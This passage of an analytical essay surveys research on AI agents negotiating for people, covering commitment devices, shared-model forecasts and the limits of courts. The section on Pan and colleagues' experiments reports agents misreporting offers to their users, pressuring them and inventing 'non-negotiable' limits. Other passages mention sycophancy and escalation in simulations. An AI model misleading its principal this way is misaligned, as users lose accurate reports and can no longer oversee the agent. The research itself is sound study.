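Anthropic's Project Deal came closer to ordinary trade. Erdogan and colleagues recount that about seventy people at the company let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week in December 2025. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods. This shows that such agents can complete real trades, but calculating a breakdown rate would also require counting the trades that would have left both people better off but never took place. An organiser could estimate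 that number from the participants' instructions to their agents, which included what they wanted and what prices they hoped for.

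## Which conditions of the human evidence hold for AI negotiators

People who bargain over wages and lawsuits can rarely prove what they privately know, and they lose a lot when talks fail. They form their own forecasts, often bargain through a representative, and rely on courts and labour law to enforce their agreements. AI negotiators may differ on any of these points. Researchers have tested only some of the differences, and much of the case for expecting fewer or more breakdowns therefore rests on argument rather than evidence.

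### Two published expectations

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to greatly reduce the transaction costs of searching, communicating and contracting. (The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that such costs shape firms and markets.) They also expect consumers' agents to withhold some information to get better prices, and firms to respond with more confusing prices. They don't claim that breakdowns will disappear, and they call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question. They present no bargaining data to support their argument about bargaining.

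*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on catastrophic failures of cooperation between very powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. Clifton adopts Fearon's explanations of war, including private information, and thinks the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) define conflict broadly. When parties' interests partly overlap, they count any outcome that could be improved for one party without hurting another. They name uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make credible promises as two major causes. They also think AI systems could help resolve conflicts by searching a wider range of settlements, monitoring agreements or mediating. But the selfish incentives behind conflict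 also lead people to adopt AI to gain an advantage.

These expectations are compatible. Ordinary deals could become cheaper and more common while rare failures between powerful parties become more destructive.

There is a little data on whether training makes breakdown more common. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which a negotiating agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to agree with people more often than an agent that imitated people. Bergemann and colleagues found the reverse when their larger model was the seller. Neither result supports a general rule about trained negotiators.

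### Proving a limit

A language model can write that an offer is below its cost, but the other side usually cannot check. DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what would change if AI negotiators could inspect each other and bind themselves. In their model, each player submits a "device", a rule that determines both what the player does and whether it reveals its private information. The rule can depend on the rules the other players submit. They assume the following:

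- A player can prove its exact private information or reveal nothing, but cannot prove anything false.
- All players start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is.
- Each device can respond to the other devices, and its owner cannot override it afterwards.
- The players share a source of random numbers that they all trust.

Under these assumptions, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that equilibrium can produce any feasible set of payoffs in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure if the others hid their information from it and tried to hold its payoff down.

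In the earlier trading example, the seller's and the buyer's values each lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both sides submit a rule that checks whether the other side has submitted the same rule. If so, it reveals its owner's value and trades at the midpoint of the two values whenever the buyer's is higher. If not, it reveals nothing and does not trade. A seller with a value of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 now trade at 0.5, whereas they would not have traded under the best procedure without proof.

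The buyer would like to pass for one with a value of 0.5, but it cannot give a false proof, and refusing to reveal anything ends the deal. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out efficient trade here, because it covers procedures that must give people a reason to report honestly, whereas these parties are unable to report dishonestly.

The result shows that complete efficiency is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that bargainers will reach it. Two devices that always refuse to trade are also in equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing only its own device. Bargaining can also fail if one device insists on the midpoint and the other insists on 60 percent of the gains. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would need to coordinate on one of several arguably fair outcomes.

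### Why the ability to disclose may not be enough

A simpler proposal, letting each side prove its position whenever it likes, can fail, as DiGiovanni and Clifton show with an example adapted from the literature on war. One country doesn't know whether its rival's army is weak or strong. If the rival lets inspectors in to prove its strength, they will also see where its defences are vulnerable.

Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100, a strong rival would win a war 80 percent of the time, and war costs each side 10. War is then worth 70 to the strong rival and 10 to the other country. If the inspection that proves the rival's strength would also reveal a weak point, and an attack on it would cost the rival 30, the rival may prefer war to being inspected. A conditional device solves this problem by revealing the information only to a country that has bound itself not to exploit the weak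 point. The two could then divide the territory 80 to 20, which leaves each of them 10 better off than war.

AI negotiators could face the same difficulty. An agent that showed its instructions to prove its price limit might also reveal its owner's deadline or its plans for the next negotiation. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that the other side may be able to read private information from an agent's code as soon as it sees the code. They suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box. The box would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that an agent's device had refused to disclose.

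They also describe programs that could act as the devices. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates unconditionally, which here means revealing its information and carrying out the agreed action. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if that program does. The unconditional option prevents the two from simulating each other forever. It also lets a cheat gain a little, but at most

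u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 percent, the limit is about 2 percent of *u*.

None of this describes existing negotiators. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and power to commit. An agent would also have to prove that it was actually running the code it shared. Separately trained neural networks might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and the resulting commitments incompatible.

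### When proof makes agreement harder

A language model's price limit is usually an instruction that its principal wrote. Even perfect proof of that instruction would show only what the agent will accept, not what the principal would. The buyer in the car example would pay up to 7,000, and the seller would take as little as 5,000. If the buyer tells its agent never to go above 5,500 and the seller tells its agent never to go below 6,500, both agents can prove their limits and the deal will still fail.

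Provable instructions can therefore encourage each party to commit to a tough position before the other does. Clifton calls this danger a "commitment race" and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. Transparency could help by letting others notice a dangerous commitment in time, but it could also make these races worse, because parties have little reason to make a commitment that nobody can see. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger.

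Simulation has a similar drawback. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Kovarik and colleagues found that agents who can simulate each other may cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

Some principals may not want an agent that can present hard evidence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that this ability can leave its owner worse off in some equilibria. In the earlier wage example, when the union put the chance of a rich firm at 45 percent, it made the safe demand of 4, and a firm that could pay 10 kept 6. If poor firms can prove their poverty at no cost and do so, the union takes silence as a sign of wealth and demands 6, so the rich firm keeps only 4. The poor firm still pays 4. There were no strikes to prevent, so proof only moves money from the rich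 firm to the union.

AI might help more by making ordinary evidence easier to check. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare sources and find discrepancies that people would need hours to find. They also suggest that agents could follow a protocol agreed in advance and disclose only relevant answers. For example, a job seeker's agent could ask about maternity leave without the employer learning that this applicant cares about it. Audited accounts or a bank's confirmation of funds could support a claim without access to anyone's code. These are still proposals, and a company that benefits from secrecy can decline to take part.

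### Cheap rounds and costly failures

AI makes it easier to bargain for another round. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is limited mainly by computing power rather than time, so it can start earlier, negotiate with many parties at once and continue for longer. For example, an agent could begin negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

This removes one cause of breakdown, running out of time, which may have happened to some players in Camerer and colleagues' ten-second game. But in the screening example, halving the cost of a strike cancelled the benefit of halving the range of what the firm could pay, so bargainers may also be more willing to risk breakdown when it costs them less.

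Which effect matters more depends on what happens when talks fail. If an agent is buying a common product, it can turn to another seller within seconds. Failure then does little harm, so both sides may make tougher offers and walk away more often. If AI agents negotiate a labour contract, messages cost little to send, but a strike still stops production and pay.

The other side also learns less from a refusal that costs little, because signalling works only if bluffing is expensive. Suppose a rich firm could save 2 by passing for a poor one, and each refused offer costs it 0.01. It could refuse 200 offers before the bluff cost more than it saved. The union would learn very little from fewer refusals than that, so the parties would need either a great many rounds or a costlier way to signal.

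Very fast offers could have the opposite effect through the Coase property, under which strikes in screening models get shorter when the uninformed side cannot commit to waiting. An agent programmed to lower its demand only once a week would restore the delay. How quickly the parties agree therefore depends on the principal's instructions as well as the speed of the technology, as Liang and Xu's distinction between a company's real patience and its agent's programmed patience suggests.

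The number of failed negotiations will also become less informative. An agent that bargains over 50 flats for a tenant who needs one will abandon at least 49 negotiations, even if nothing has gone wrong. The landlords may still be worse off. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence from job markets, where AI has made applications so easy to produce that employers struggle to screen them. If sellers cannot tell serious buyers from agents that are only collecting offers, they may stop making good offers early in a negotiation.

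### Forecasts from the same model

Expectations diverge only if the two sides make different forecasting mistakes. If both sides give the same case file to the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built on one underlying model may find it easier to reason about each other. They raise this as a possibility rather than measuring how closely the systems' forecasts agree, and their point is more about predicting another agent than predicting a judge.

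The speeding-driver example shows roughly how much shared mistakes could matter. Priest and Klein assumed that the two sides' errors were independent. The table shows what happens when the errors are correlated, for a case exactly at the speed limit and with the same threshold for trial as before. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in each side's error comes from a mistake they share.

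| Correlation between the two sides' errors | Cases that go to trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | about 15% |
| 0.9 | about 2% |
| 1 | 0% |

Mistakes that both sides' models share prevent trials without making the forecasts more accurate. If both models overestimate the driver's speed by 5 miles per hour, the parties agree on her chances in court and settle, but she pays too much. A low trial rate would then hide the error, and there would be fewer judgments to correct it.

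Private information would remain even if both sides used copies of the same model. In the earlier example, the plaintiff knew only that her chance of winning was between 40 and 80 percent. Both copies could calculate the same range, but the defendant's copy would also have the true figure, and a quarter of cases would still go to trial. Most of the failed bargains in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments were between copies of the same model, so sharing a model does not guarantee agreement.

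Copies of one model may also forecast differently once they have different roles, as the students in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment did. An instruction to represent the plaintiff, or conversations with a confident client, might bias a model in the same way. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI assistants tend to agree with users' beliefs at the expense of the truth, and that a history of interaction with the user often strengthens this tendency. If both clients are optimistic, two copies could therefore drift towards opposite forecasts. This is an inference, because that research did not measure forecasts in a dispute.

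Researchers could test how far AI negotiators' forecasting mistakes overlap by giving models the same case files and asking for forecasts before and after assigning them a side. They could compare two copies of one model with two different models. Adding conversations with optimistic clients would then show how much of the overlap remains when the models represent someone.

When the parties do trust one forecast, they may be able to use it instead of fighting. Clifton describes two countries that dispute a territory they cannot divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each and a war would cost each side 10. Both trust a simulator that gives the first country a 60 percent chance of winning. War would then be worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, but if they let a random draw from the simulator decide instead, they can expect 60 and 40. The problems of private information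 and commitment remain, because the simulator needs truthful information about both armies and the loser has to honour the result.

Forecasts may diverge more when only one side uses AI. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that failures of information are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and humanity, partly because the two would analyse information differently and partly because it is hard to measure what AI systems can do and understand how they work. His argument concerns future systems with broadly human abilities, not today's purchasing agents, but it shows that the benefit of similar forecasts depends on the forecasters being similar.

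### What passes between an agent and its principal

The Mexican experiments suggested that information given to a lawyer may never influence an absent client. The same question arises for AI agents, and Pan and colleagues have direct data on it from 11,200 negotiations. These covered eight models and seven games, including haggling over a price, dividing $100 and sharing out camping supplies. Both agents in each negotiation used the same model.

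In the basic condition, each agent received a written description of what its user wanted. In the main comparison, one agent instead had a user it could consult privately, who had to approve the final deal. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The user never saw the messages between the two agents and learned about the talks only from its own agent.

Pan and colleagues also tested users who participated less. One gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you." Another answered properly before the negotiation but gave stock replies once it began. The table shows the change in the user's average payout compared with the basic condition, and how often the agent misled or improperly pressured its user.

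| User's involvement | Change in payout | Agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Stock replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Full answers before the negotiation only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Full answers throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

User involvement helped agents most in simple contests over money, where the payout rose by 36 percent in the buying and selling game and 26 percent in the $100 game. The payout hardly changed in the two games where agents could gain by finding out which goods each side valued more. Involvement thus seems to have helped agents claim a larger share more than it helped them discover better trades.

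Agents with a user also bargained for longer, making 5.0 offers on average compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and usually conceded in smaller steps. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent for agents without a user. In one negotiation, the user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". If both agents did this, each could believe that no deal was possible even when both users would have accepted one.

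Agents misled their users most often by misreporting, which occurred in about 13 percent of negotiations. An agent might overstate the other side's offer or leave out an important alternative. One pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Misreports like this could lead a user to reject a good deal or accept a bad one. Some form of misconduct toward the user occurred in 50 percent of negotiations for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

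The higher payouts do not show whether breakdowns became more or less common. An agent could raise its user's average payout by reaching more deals, or by getting good enough terms in its deals to outweigh some extra failures. Besides being watched, an agent with a user had to learn the user's preferences by asking and get consent before it could finish. The stock replies help to separate these influences, because they brought no gain in payout but still produced much of the misconduct.

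The Mexican lawyers had a financial reason to keep a case going, whereas the agents gained nothing from misleading their users. Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between misconduct and payout, and describe the misconduct as a failure of the agents, not a successful tactic. It may therefore be easier to remedy in agents than in lawyers. A principal could read the full record of the negotiation, or have a separate program compare the agent's reports with it. The experiment tested neither remedy, and its users were simulated. Real users might notice a false report, or might be too busy to check.

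The company that supplies the agent may bring back some conflicts of interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from agents that a shopping site or other platform provides. A platform's agent may have more information about the products but may also steer the user towards deals that benefit the platform. Even an agent without this conflict has to understand what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be easier for someone selling a house, who cares mostly about price and speed, than for a buyer, who also cares about schools, commuting, safety and many other things.

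### Bargaining with and without a court

When AI agents bargain for people and companies, those principals can often still rely on courts to enforce contracts and to end disputes that the parties fail to settle. These protections may become less certain if it is unclear who is responsible for what an agent does. Shahidi and colleagues describe an open dispute over whether the person who delegates a decision or the company that develops the system should bear the cost of harm. The European Union extended product liability to software in 2024, but rules on compensation for harm do not by themselves determine whether a principal must honour a bad bargain.

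If a principal could disown its agent's promises, those promises would be less useful to it, because the other side might demand payment in advance or refuse a deal that it would have accepted from a human representative. Uncertain identity has a similar effect. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person may run many agents under different names, and propose verified identities and reputations. Without them, an agent could bluff, walk away and return under another name.

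The problem is harder where no authority can enforce agreements, as between states. Even with better information, states could still fight because they cannot make binding promises, which is Fearon's other cause of war. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose their devices partly for situations where central institutions have failed or nobody has built them. Binding code would replace the court, but the parties would still need compatible technology and a reason to trust it.

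Courts and laws also limit which commitments people can make. Clifton notes that the law typically does not let people arrange to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat. AI agents that could make any commitment might use that power for extortion. Hammond and colleagues add that commitments can defend against threats, as when a government refuses in advance to negotiate with terrorists. Greater power to commit could therefore prevent some breakdowns and cause others, depending on which commitments the rules allow.

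Hammond and colleagues cite experiments on conflict between language models. In tests of 15 models that shared fisheries, pastures or the right to pollute, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. In a separate simulation of eight nations, all five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. These results are a reason for caution about giving models control where no authority can limit the damage, but they are not evidence that private information caused the failures. Testing that would require comparing agents that knew more about each other with agents that knew less.

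Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the future of systems of AI agents as a design choice, because people can still develop the institutions that shape how agents interact. For bargaining, the choices include which claims an agent must be able to prove, who can inspect its record and what happens when two agents fail to agree.
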